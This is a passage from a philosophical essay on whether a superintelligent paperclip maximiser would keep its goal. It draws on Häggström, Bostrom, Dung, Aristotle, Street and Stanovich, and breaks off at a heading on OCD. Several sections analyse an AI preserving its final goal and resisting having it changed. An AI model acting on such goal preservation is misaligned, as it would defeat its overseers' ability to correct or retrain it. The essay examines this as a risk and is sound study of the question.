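They find all four implausible, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Someone whose parents raised them to count grains of sand could still come to think it was a waste of time.

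Häggström also rejects the first option, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever we can. He rejects the fourth because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so an AI that still acts on the old goal hasn't revised it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has rejected the drug but keeps taking it, seems to be an exception. By Häggström's definition, taking the drug would still be the addict's goal. This is a reasonable way to talk about a machine if we mainly want to know what it will do, though it sounds wrong for a person.

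Häggström leaves the second option open. A superintelligence would think about its instrumental goals all the time, because choosing good ones is much of what intelligence is for. How often it would think about its final goal is less clear. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, but Häggström calls it a wild extrapolation to infer that a superintelligence would do it even more. He says the answer may depend on the machine's design.

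His main defence is the third option.

### Why an agent usually keeps its goal

Suppose something makes the paperclip maximiser wonder whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. Häggström describes what happens next:

1. To compare the two goals, the maximiser needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
2. It is only considering a change, so its goal is still to maximise paperclips, and that goal is its standard.
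3. It therefore asks whether keeping its goal or switching to ecosystems would lead to more paperclips.
4. Keeping the goal nearly always would, so it keeps the goal.

This tendency is called goal preservation, and it doesn't require emotional attachment to the goal. In a short summary of his work, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other team, which would make his old team less likely to win. So the change would be bad by the standard of what he wants now.

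Bostrom thinks preserving a goal is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another computer may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard, and then to pursue that instead.

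This answer is too easy. Someone could use the same method to prove that nobody ever falls out of love, by saying that anyone who seemed to had never really been in love. If every change of final goal counts as evidence of a hidden final goal that stayed the same, no example could show that final goals change. The four steps are more persuasive because they describe how a certain kind of machine would make a decision, and such a machine has no other standard to apply.

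People don't seem to work this way. Bostrom points out that we often let our goals drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. A couple who don't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake once it arrives. He suggests they may already want to become people who love somebody in that way, or may want the experience of being parents, which happens to bring the new goal with it. People also have conflicting goals, and may change some to reduce the conflict.

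In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung offers two other replies to the point that humans revise their final goals. Perhaps our true final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. Or perhaps humans revise their final goals but AI systems won't, because they are very different from us. The first reply leaves out most of what people care about. For example, a man who falls in love with opera at fifty wants to hear it for its own sake, even though he doesn't need it to survive.

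The second reply is better, and Bostrom's examples help explain why. The person raised to count sand presumably also likes company, gets bored and wants to sleep, so they can judge counting by how it affects the rest of their life, whereas the paperclip maximiser has no other goal to judge paperclips by. Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence and changes of goal go together in humans, but all humans have many goals.

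### Rigidity and the heroin addict

Müller and Cannon treat a fixed goal as a sign that the agent can't think beyond it. Häggström suggests that it might instead be a sign of clarity, since the maximiser knows what it wants and ignores everything that has no bearing on it. We try one way of life after another and worry about the meaning of life, partly because we don't know what our final goals are or whether we have any. This uncertainty also makes it easy for other people to influence what we want.

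He thinks one of the nearest human equivalents is a heroin addict who steals his mother's welfare money to buy his next shot. The addict might understand very well that she will go hungry.

The comparison works only for an addict like Frankfurt's willing one, since an unwilling addict is less clear than most people about what he wants. Even then, it shows only that a goal can be fixed and overriding. It doesn't show whether addiction leaves someone's ability to plan intact, because robbing one's mother takes very little planning.

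Häggström shows that rigid goals needn't be a failure of intelligence, but his suggestion that our flexibility about goals is mere confusion is harder to accept. Someone who spends ten years making money and then decides that friendship matters more may have been confused about what she wanted all along, or she may have discovered something about the value of money and friendship. Which description is right depends on whether there are facts about their value to discover.

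### Good reasons to change a goal

Goal preservation has exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser. It can read the maximiser's code, so the maximiser can't fool it. It offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. Otherwise, it will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

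Even this may depend on how the maximiser makes decisions. Häggström notes that the offer would probably fail against an agent that followed functional decision theory, a controversial theory designed partly to protect agents from blackmail. Roughly, such an agent considers what would happen if it were the kind of agent that gives in, and it refuses because nobody gains by threatening an agent that never does.

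Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe three conditions likely to hold in most cases where an AI would want a new goal: the AI expects the change to be good by the standard of its old goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its goal.

For example, suppose that Alice could help the maximiser make 10 extra tonnes of paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its output by 3 tonnes. Once she has helped, it will do better to break its promise, because it will then have 10 extra tonnes instead of 7. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't help, and the maximiser gets no extra paperclips. But suppose Alice first sees the maximiser change its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 5 tonnes. Breaking the promise would then be worth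 5 tonnes (10 − 5), and keeping it would be worth 7. Alice can therefore trust the maximiser, which ends up with 7 extra tonnes instead of none.

How much an agent would change its goal depends on the other agents around it. If it is much more powerful than everyone else, it doesn't need to impress them and can keep its goal. If it has a few powerful rivals, it would probably change its goal somewhat. If it is competing for survival with many equals, Miller and colleagues expect it to replace almost all of its original goal with one that makes other agents treat it well. Their paper opens with a story in which a paperclip maximiser makes one concession after another until paperclips are only a small part of what it wants.

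They present this as a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, but only to a version in which intelligence and goals can combine freely in every environment. An agent with no rivals could still be highly intelligent and want only paperclips.

Bostrom lists some other exceptions. An agent might change its goal because others want it to, or because storing part of the goal takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion.

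In nearly all these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves the old goal. None of them involves discovering that the old goal was worthless. An agent that wanted worthwhile goals could make that discovery and would behave much as Lindenfors expected, but only because it already wanted something besides paperclips.

Miller and colleagues ask us to imagine arguing with a powerful maximiser that is about to turn us into paperclips. If it had miscalculated, we could point that out. Otherwise, they wonder what we could say that would matter to it, except that sparing us would eventually mean more paperclips. A moral realist might want to tell it that killing us is wrong.

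### The argument from moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If it is right, a far better reasoner than any human might discover that paperclips aren't worth a planet, much as it might discover a new theorem. The argument has three premises:

1. There are truths about what is worth pursuing that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
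2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find them.
3. An agent that found them would act on them.

If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would stop maximising paperclips, unless the moral truths favoured making them. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute every part of it. He had already considered moral realism as a challenge to his view in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019).

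The first premise supports only a weak conclusion by itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that humans and AI would have just "a decent chance" of agreeing about moral values if moral truths were as real as mathematical ones, because we would still not know what those truths were or how anyone discovers them. It also points out that moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken.

Bostrom can accept the first premise, that there are moral facts which any fully rational agent would understand, because a maximiser that failed to understand them might still plan very well.

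Müller and Cannon suggest that somebody could save the orthogonality thesis by claiming that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They think this would be a strange claim for people who fear human extinction, because extinction would then be bad only according to those people's own ethics, and they could never discuss the matter with anyone who disagreed. Häggström regards this as a straw man. He is very sceptical about moral realism, yet says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. People can also object to human extinction without a theory of objective value.

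### Would intelligence find the truths?

We usually expect people who reason well about other things to reason better about morality too. Dung mentions an argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish, so they hardly needed exceptional insight to oppose Hitler. The others had grown up caring about at least some people, and intelligence may have helped them apply that concern, but a machine might have no such concern to start from.

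Bostrom replies that an agent could have flawless instrumental rationality but lack another faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. Similarly, a person with no sense of smell can be an excellent chemist without knowing what ammonia smells like.

A forum post, *The Domain of Orthogonality*, argues that this reply covers fewer cases than it seems to. A machine that wanted to turn everybody into paperclips would have to predict how people would try to stop it, which would require understanding their morals. If those morals reflect moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them, the machine would no longer want to carry out the plan. The post allows for exceptions, such as a machine so powerful that nothing people did could affect it. It also admits that a machine might know moral truths only implicitly, which might not be enough to motivate it.

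But predicting people requires knowing what they think is right, not whether they are correct. To guess what a vegetarian will choose at a buffet, we need to know that she thinks eating meat is wrong, but we don't need to agree with her. Someone who isn't superstitious can also predict who will avoid walking under a ladder.

The post makes a better point about Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would be terrible at it, because he would keep scheduling his most painful operations for Tuesdays. So whether a blind spot hurts an agent's performance can depend on the agent's goal. Anyone who claims that a moral blind spot would ruin a paperclip maximiser has to explain which of its plans would go wrong.

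According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as part of his evidence. If so, removing a machine's moral sensitivity might also damage its ability to solve problems. Railton's view would make an immoral superintelligence less likely, though he doesn't say one is impossible.

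Dung replies that this confuses moral ability with moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and at writing papers on ethics, and still not care. This is a good reply if Railton means only knowledge. But being "responsive" to somebody's pain might include being moved by it. If so, Railton's suggestion is about what a machine has to care about to learn, and experiments should test it.

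### Would the truths move the agent?

The third premise is a form of moral internalism. According to strong internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Hume disagreed, and Bostrom adds that even if a belief gives an agent some motivation, a stronger desire might outweigh it.

Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligence could see what it morally ought to do but lack the motivation to do it. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But these last two questions are about a machine with no motivation at all, whereas the paperclip maximiser lacks only moral motivation and has all the motivation it needs to make paperclips.

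Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument, and claims that a superintelligence still might not be moral. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no urge to act on it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but never follows it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist, but they say the professor isn't sincerely judging that he ought to do anything, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call right.

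Internalism allows for a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then turns us all into paperclips. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. Denying that the machine made a moral judgement doesn't change what it does.

Many internalists hold weaker views. Some think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and others think that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not meet those conditions, or its desire to make paperclips might outweigh its motivation to act morally.

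The argument has only modest support among philosophers who specialise in metaethics, the study of what morality is. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

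### Häggström's reservations

Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but he doesn't think he has refuted it. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips. If the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence can't have such a goal. He therefore gives the Tall Order some probability, which reduces the risk from AI but doesn't remove it.

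He also describes possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. We can think of an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects. It could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that these are extremes, and that there might be a moderate number of resting places. Where the goal settled would then depend on where it started, just as rain falling on hills ends up in one of several lakes depending on which side of a ridge it lands. Designers might be unable to give a superintelligence any goal they liked, but they could try to start it with one that would lead to the resting place they wanted.

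Even if the Tall Order is true, a machine that discovered the correct morality and judged its goals by it might not spare us. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence would then have a strong moral reason to turn everything, including us, into whatever matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and let the rest of the accessible universe be used to maximize pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it.

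### Which premise carries the dispute

The argument from moral realism needs all three of its premises, but the disagreement about the paperclip maximiser is mainly about the third, that a superintelligence would act on the moral truths it knew. Bostrom can accept that there are moral truths, and Dung can accept that a superintelligence would know them, but the machine might still carry on making paperclips.

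The third premise is less secure than it can seem, because "find" has two meanings. To find a moral truth might mean being able to state it, defend it and work out what follows from it. Great competence would probably be enough for that, but an agent could do all of it and still ignore the truth. Finding it might instead mean judging sincerely, in the strong internalist's sense, that one ought to act on it. The agent would then have to be moved, but we would no longer have reason to think that competence was enough to find it. If "find" has the first meaning in the second premise and the second meaning in the third, the argument has the same fault that Müller and Cannon identified in the argument for existential risk.

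Dung says a critic of the orthogonality thesis would instead have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. Railton's suggestion might be developed into a claim of this kind. Against such a claim, Dung points out that reinforcement learning can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare. But he leaves open whether any reward could train a system to perform the wide range of difficult tasks that a superintelligence could, and whether systems trained in other ways have final goals at all.

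## Cleverness, rationality and wisdom

People who accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and would keep its goal, still tend to feel that it lacks something. What it lacks may be practical wisdom rather than intelligence. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness in *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. We admire it if the goal is good and call it "mere smartness" if the goal is bad, but the ability is the same. Practical wisdom is the ability to work out what makes for a good life as a whole, not only for one part of it, such as health or strength.

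### Why wisdom needs cleverness

Aristotle thought that nobody could be practically wise without being clever. A man who wants to comfort his grieving sister but doesn't know what to say may make things worse. Aristotle compared good impulses without reason to a strong body that stumbles badly because it can't see.

A person can be clever without being practically wise, because a clever person can begin from any goal. Aristotle mentions a bad man who calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get, which is a great evil. On Aristotle's account, practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best and then works out what to do. The bad man does the second step well, but his premise is wrong because wickedness distorts his view of what is best. Aristotle thinks only a good person sees this clearly, and so concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

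Aristotle says that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgement about what to do, but not their judgement about the angles of a triangle. Even a thoroughly bad person could therefore be a first-rate geometer. This account is also consistent with a paperclip maximiser proving theorems.

Aristotle also gives a way to distinguish wisdom from skill. A carpenter who makes a wobbly table on purpose is a better carpenter than one who makes it by accident. But someone who wrecks her own life on purpose is no wiser than someone who does so by accident, and is probably less wise. Competence is like carpentry in this respect, since a grandmaster who deliberately loses to his small daughter is still just as good at chess.

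It is less clear whether Aristotle would find the maximiser's fault in its thinking or in its desires. He says that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes us take the right means, which suggests that the fault starts in its desires. But he also thinks that wickedness deceives people about what is best, which implies that there is a truth about what is best and that the maximiser could be mistaken about it.

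That truth might vary from one kind of creature to another. Aristotle says that what is good for men differs from what is good for fishes, and he reports that people credit even some animals with practical wisdom because they look ahead for their own lives. A defender of the maximiser could argue that paperclips are its good just as water is the fish's. But a fish dies without water, whereas the maximiser's machinery would run equally well if it made spoons, so paperclips are only something it wants.

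### Four strange agents

Aristotle's criticism of the bad man relies on a view about what is good for human beings. A more modest criticism would be that some aims are irrational in themselves, as believing a contradiction is, whatever the truth about the good life. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* describes instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational. Instrumentalists usually add that our final goals can't be.

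Philosophers have invented four agents who seem to have irrational goals without any failure of reasoning:

- Derek Parfit's hedonist cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows exactly how much it will hurt.
- John Rawls's mathematician is gifted enough to earn his living by solving hard problems for a fee, but the only thing he enjoys is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns.
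- Warren Quinn's radio man has a disposition to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't dislike silence.
- Allan Gibbard's coherent anorexic would rather starve to death than lose her trim figure. She has no false beliefs about her body or about what will happen to her, and she would keep this preference however long she thought about it.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence let him avoid the question of whether Parfit's man is irrational. The answer depends on which details we add to the story.

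### Operations on Tuesday

In Parfit's version, the man minds pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives, and this makes him bad at getting what he wants. If he needs a painful operation, he books it for a Tuesday. When the day comes he dreads it, so he moves the operation to the following Tuesday, which doesn't trouble him. He does the same a week later and may never have the operation.

The philosopher Sharon Street defended a different version of this man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she set Parfit's version aside because in it the man's earlier selves plot to make his Tuesday self suffer and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week. That is a conflict between goals, like the unwilling addict's, so it doesn't help much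 in deciding whether one consistent goal can be irrational.

Street therefore imagines a man called Indy, who has the same attitude to Tuesday pain every day of the week. An odd evolutionary history has left him with a regular cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels pain but it doesn't upset him, rather like a monk walking on hot coals. It seems quite sensible for him to prefer having his operations on Tuesdays.

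The blog post objects that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it must be Tuesday. He is trying to avoid suffering, as most of us are, and it so happens that he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. To find out whether he is indifferent to Tuesdays as such, the post offers him a choice:

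1. On Tuesday, a machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by first convincing him that it is Wednesday.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent to it but no longer seems sensible. The post concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as ever.

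This isolates the preference well, but the final verdict is still an intuition. A man who chooses Tuesday has predicted the result correctly and will get what he chose. His exception seems wrong because it is arbitrary. He treats suffering as a reason to avoid something on the other six days of the week, and he can't say what is different about Tuesday.

The paperclip maximiser isn't arbitrary in quite this way. A closer match to Parfit's man would be a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible but didn't count those it made on Tuesdays. The ordinary maximiser can't give a reason for wanting paperclips rather than staples, but most people also run out of reasons when someone keeps asking why they like the sea. So even if Parfit's man is irrational, it doesn't follow that the maximiser is.

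### Aliens and confused people

Street's defence of such agents comes from her general view about reasons, which she calls Humean constructivism. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, illustrates it with Laura, who thinks she has a reason to order bluefin tuna. Whether she is right depends on everything else she values and on the facts. If she wouldn't knowingly eat an endangered species, and bluefin tuna is endangered, she is making a mistake by her own standards, even if she never finds out. She can also go wrong by forgetting what she knows when the waiter arrives, or by never imagining that there was anything to consider.

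People can therefore be badly mistaken about what they have reason to do, but on this view their own values would reveal every such mistake. An agent that knew all the facts, was perfectly consistent and still wanted something bizarre would be making no mistake. Hopster calls such agents "ideally coherent eccentrics", and if Street is right, Rawls's mathematician could be one.

Most of us picture Rawls's grass-counting mathematician as an unhappy human being. Rawls remarked that the man might be neurotic and might have started counting grass to avoid other people. If so, counting isn't his final goal, and he has probably chosen a poor way to cope with whatever frightens him.

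For the argument to work, the case must include none of that. The mathematician never feels bored or lonely. He knows what other people get from friendship and music, and it doesn't tempt him. At seventy, after forty years of counting grass, he wishes only that he had counted more. He now seems more like an alien than a confused man, and it is hard to say what he has got wrong. Street argues that such cases look like confusion only while we leave out the details and supply human ones. Rawls also accepted that, if this really was the man's nature, counting grass was what was good for him.

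Gibbard's anorexic is the hardest of the four to see this way, because she is human and we can't easily stop imagining her hunger or her parents. We could compare her with a mountaineer who knows that a climb will probably kill him and goes anyway. Some people would call him mad, but few would say he had made an error in logic. Gibbard thinks that people who call the anorexic irrational are expressing their own standards for how to live, not reporting a flaw in her reasoning. Real patients may not be coherent in the same way, since prolonged starvation can shrink the brain.

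The usual objection to Street's view is that it excuses too many people. Gibbard also imagined a Caligula who tortures people for fun, knows all the facts and is entirely consistent. Street's view implies that this Caligula is correct to think he has a reason to torture. We can still try to stop him, because we have reasons of our own. But according to Hopster, the philosopher Michael Bratman finds it plausible that we ordinarily think Caligula has no reason to torture.

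Hopster replies that ordinary thinking is less absolute than philosophers suppose. He cites a 2011 study by Sarkissian and colleagues, in which people were sure that someone from their own culture could be wrong about a moral question, but much less sure about people from very different cultures or aliens. In another study, by Wright and colleagues, most people classed both early abortion and robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as moral issues. They treated the abortion question as having an objective answer in only 15% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for the robbery.

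These results don't help Hopster much with Caligula, who is human and whose goal most people would surely group with robbing banks. They are more relevant to the paperclip maximiser. If people's sense that others must share their values fades as those others become stranger, it is a poor guide to a machine that shares none of our history. People's answers in experiments can't show whether the maximiser has a reason to spare us, only that our confidence about it may come from imagining something like a person.

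Some philosophers still hope to show that final desires are open to criticism. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that they are, because fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, he says his old answer was wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Such an argument would have to show that an agent that wants only paperclips is defective as an agent, not just dangerous.

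### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe made a different claim in her book *Intention*. Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but doesn't want it for anything. We would probably ask whether the mud was a symbol of something, or whether he liked the look of it. If he kept saying no, we would wonder whether he wanted the mud at all, or whether he understood the word "want", rather than conclude that he had an irrational desire.

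Anscombe's test is easy to pass because almost any point will do. The grass counter passes it by saying that he enjoys counting. Bruckner observes in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* that it is hard to see what the grass counter sees in his hobby. But that difficulty has as much to do with us as with him, just as it does when we can't see what some people get from golf.

The radio man fails the test because he sees nothing good about having a radio on and just finds himself reaching for the switch. Quinn argued that this disposition doesn't give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. If a bare disposition can't give us reasons, then ordinary desires must give us reasons only because we see something good in what we desire. That would count against instrumentalism, the view that reasoning starts from whatever we happen to want.

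Bostrom doesn't say whether the paperclip maximiser is more like the grass counter or the radio man. If it enjoys paperclips, or they seem good to it in some other way, it wants them in Anscombe's sense. If it has no experiences and no idea of anything being good, perhaps it doesn't want paperclips and has no reason to make them.

The radio man could still be very good at turning on radios. He could pick the lock of a neighbour's flat, or get her to let him in by saying he had come to read the meter. Anscombe wrote that the primitive sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and a maximiser that is taking the planet apart for its iron is certainly trying to get paperclips. Even if we stopped saying that it "wants" them, we would still have to predict what it would do next.

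### Dysrationalia

Psychologists separate intelligence from rationality for reasons unrelated to strange goals. In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) proposed a new learning disability modelled on dyslexia. A dyslexic child reads much less well than we would expect from their intelligence. Stanovich's Scientific American article *Rational and Irrational Thought* defines dysrationalia as the inability to think and behave rationally "despite having adequate intelligence". An engineer with a high IQ who puts his pension into an obvious pyramid scheme might be an example.

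The 1993 paper was partly about definitions. If a disability is defined as a gap between IQ and some other ability, the number of people who have it depends on what IQ tests include. If the tests included enough questions about pyramid schemes, the engineer's IQ would fall until the gap disappeared, but he would be just as likely to lose his pension.

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West prefer to treat intelligence and rationality as separate abilities. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded their work, reports that they want a separate test for rationality rather than a better IQ test, and that they have outlined one with 20 parts. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) call for a "rationality quotient" to go with IQ, though they grant that performance on most mental tasks is somewhat related to general intelligence. In a newspaper column, Stanovich (2009)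 argued that errors in medical and legal decisions have more to do with rationality than with intelligence, and that schools and businesses could reduce these errors by teaching people how to think.

*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) measured that relationship in 331 people. Two of the tests measured whether people ignore the base rate, which is how common something is. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a medical test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Someone who ignores the base rate will think the chance is much higher. Another test measured whether people think two things are more likely to be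 true together than one of them alone. The last test covered how people check whether a rule is true, since many look only for evidence that would confirm it.

Rationality and general intelligence had a correlation of 0.54, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means one predicts the other perfectly. Differences in intelligence accounted for about 29% of the differences in rationality (0.54 squared). If both abilities follow the usual bell curve, about 32% of people with above-average intelligence would be less rational than average.

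That is quite a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, and it is between underlying abilities, with the random error in each test removed. It doesn't suggest that intelligence and rationality are barely related. But there were only four tests, and Burgoyne and colleagues found a common ability behind some of them but not all.

Other kinds of irrationality seem to have no such connection. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Stanovich and West that found no correlation between cognitive ability and myside bias, the tendency to judge claims in a way that favours what we already think. In this respect, at least, more intelligent people are apparently no better than anyone else at questioning themselves, although people often assume that a more intelligent agent would be. Myside bias concerns opinions, however, and someone might be stubborn about politics but willing to reconsider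 what they want from life.

One explanation for the gap between intelligence and rationality is that intelligence tests measure what people can do, while rationality also depends on what they are inclined to do. Burgoyne and colleagues give a well-known example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. Nearly any adult can do this sum, but many don't check their first answer.

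If dysrationalia is intelligence without good judgement about evidence and risk, it is not what is wrong with the paperclip maximiser. The maximiser would never neglect a base rate, because bad estimates would mean fewer paperclips, and it would solve the bat-and-ball problem correctly.

### Thin and broad rationality

Tests like these measure what Stanovich, borrowing terms from the social theorist Jon Elster, calls thin rationality. Under a thin theory, people are rational if they act sensibly given their goals and beliefs, whatever those are. A broad theory also requires that the beliefs fit the evidence and that the goals are worth having.

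A man who spends every weekend polishing a car he never drives is rational in the thin sense if he has chosen the right polish and doesn't scratch the paint. To judge whether he is rational in the broad sense, we would also want to know whether he is right to believe that the car will be very valuable one day, and whether he has any good reason to want a shiny car he never drives.

The maximiser does extremely well by the thin standard. Its beliefs also fit the evidence, so if it fails by the broad standard, the fault must lie in its goal. To evaluate final goals, Stanovich uses Frankfurt's second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Broad rationality would require a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes to do something about the conflict, perhaps by giving up smoking or by deciding that he doesn't mind being a smoker.

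If broad rationality means only that an agent's desires fit together in this way, the maximiser has it, because it wants paperclips and wants to go on wanting them. The unwilling addict doesn't have it. Most of us don't either, since we are often ashamed of what we want, so by this standard the maximiser is more rational than most people.

A broad theory could count the maximiser as falling short only if it included a standard that doesn't come from the agent's own desires. One such standard would be that no goal is rational if pursuing it means killing everybody. Many people would accept that, but it is a claim about what matters, and psychologists can't test it the way they test whether someone neglects base rates. Such a theory would be close to Aristotle's view that nobody can be wise without being good.

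### Intelligent but not wise

We could call the maximiser intelligent but not wise, as people already do with clever swindlers. This lets us criticise the machine's goal without suggesting that its plans are likely to fail, a mistake people make when they take comfort from calling it stupid. Ana, who thinks the maximiser is highly intelligent, and Ben, who thinks it isn't, could probably both accept the description.

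Ana and Ben might mean different things by "not wise", though. "Wise" is vaguer than "intelligent" and at least as much of a compliment. Ana may mean only that she dislikes the machine's goal, while Ben may mean that the machine has failed to see something true. If they stopped at "not wise", they would agree on the phrase without resolving their original disagreement.

The phrase also covers people and machines with very different problems. The engineer who lost his pension needs to learn about risk, and the unwilling addict needs help to do what he already wants to do. Neither would help the maximiser, which already understands risk and is doing what it wants to do. Someone would have to give it a different goal to change its behaviour, and it would resist that.

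Calling an agent "intelligent but not wise" suggests that wisdom will come later, as it sometimes does in people. Aristotle said that the young can be good mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom takes experience. But even if a paperclip maximiser learned from a million years of experience, it would mostly learn how to make paperclips.

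## Obsessive-compulsive disorder as an analogy

Psychologists have tested the intelligence, memory and planning of many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), whereas we can only guess how the minds of invented characters such as the grass counter and the radio man would work. People roughly picture the paperclip maximiser as a working mind with a pointless aim. A man with OCD who goes back forty times to check that he locked his front door seems to fit that picture, except that he usually wishes he could stop.

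### Obsessions, compulsions and insight

The DSM-5, the current American manual of mental disorders, defines obsessions as recurrent thoughts, urges or images that feel intrusive and unwanted. Most people find their obsessions distressing, and try to ignore them or cancel them out with some other thought or act. Compulsions are repeated physical or mental acts, such as washing, checking or counting, that a person feels driven to perform because of an obsession or a rigid rule. The person hopes to reduce their distress or prevent something dreadful, but the compulsion either has no realistic connection with what they fear or is clearly excessive. For a diagnosis, the symptoms must also take up a lot of time, such as more than an hour a day, or cause serious distress or difficulty in everyday life.

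In obsessive-compulsive disorder, an obsession is a recurring, distressing thought rather than a goal. A man who keeps picturing his house on fire wants it to stay standing, as anyone would, and he checks the cooker because the picture frightens him.

Clinicians also record the patient's insight, meaning how strongly the patient believes the fear is justified. Suppose the man checks his cooker thirty times before he goes out. He has good or fair insight if he thinks the house probably won't burn down if he doesn't check, or is unsure whether it will. He has poor insight if he thinks it probably will, and no insight if he is certain it will. Most patients have good or fair insight, so their compulsions are usually ego-dystonic. The young mother Denys describes can spend five hours a day washing her hands, yet she knows her thoughts are absurd.

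A patient with no insight doesn't have this conflict. If he believes that only thirty checks can save his house, then checking thirty times is a reasonable plan. His mistake is a false belief about one subject, cookers, rather than a strange final goal. Patients with good insight check against their own judgement, but neither kind of patient typically values checking for its own sake.

### The personality disorder

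People with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, which is distinct from OCD despite the similar name, are preoccupied with order, perfection and control. They may get so absorbed in lists and rules that they lose sight of what the lists are for, or refuse to delegate a task unless the other person does it exactly their way. They generally think their standards are right. A man with the personality disorder straightens the towels because he thinks they ought to be straight, whereas a man with OCD may hate having to do it.

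People with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder tend to endorse their aims, so they resemble the paperclip maximiser more than the typical OCD patient does. But they are poor evidence about whether an endorsed fixation damages competence, because the damage is partly what gets them diagnosed. An accountant who polishes a report until she misses the deadline shows one of the signs of the disorder. Another accountant who loves order just as much, but finishes early and runs a contented office, would not come to a clinician's attention.

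The maximiser also wouldn't share the rigidity. It would hand in an imperfect report if that led to more paperclips, and it would delegate to any machine that made them faster.

### Intelligence in people with OCD

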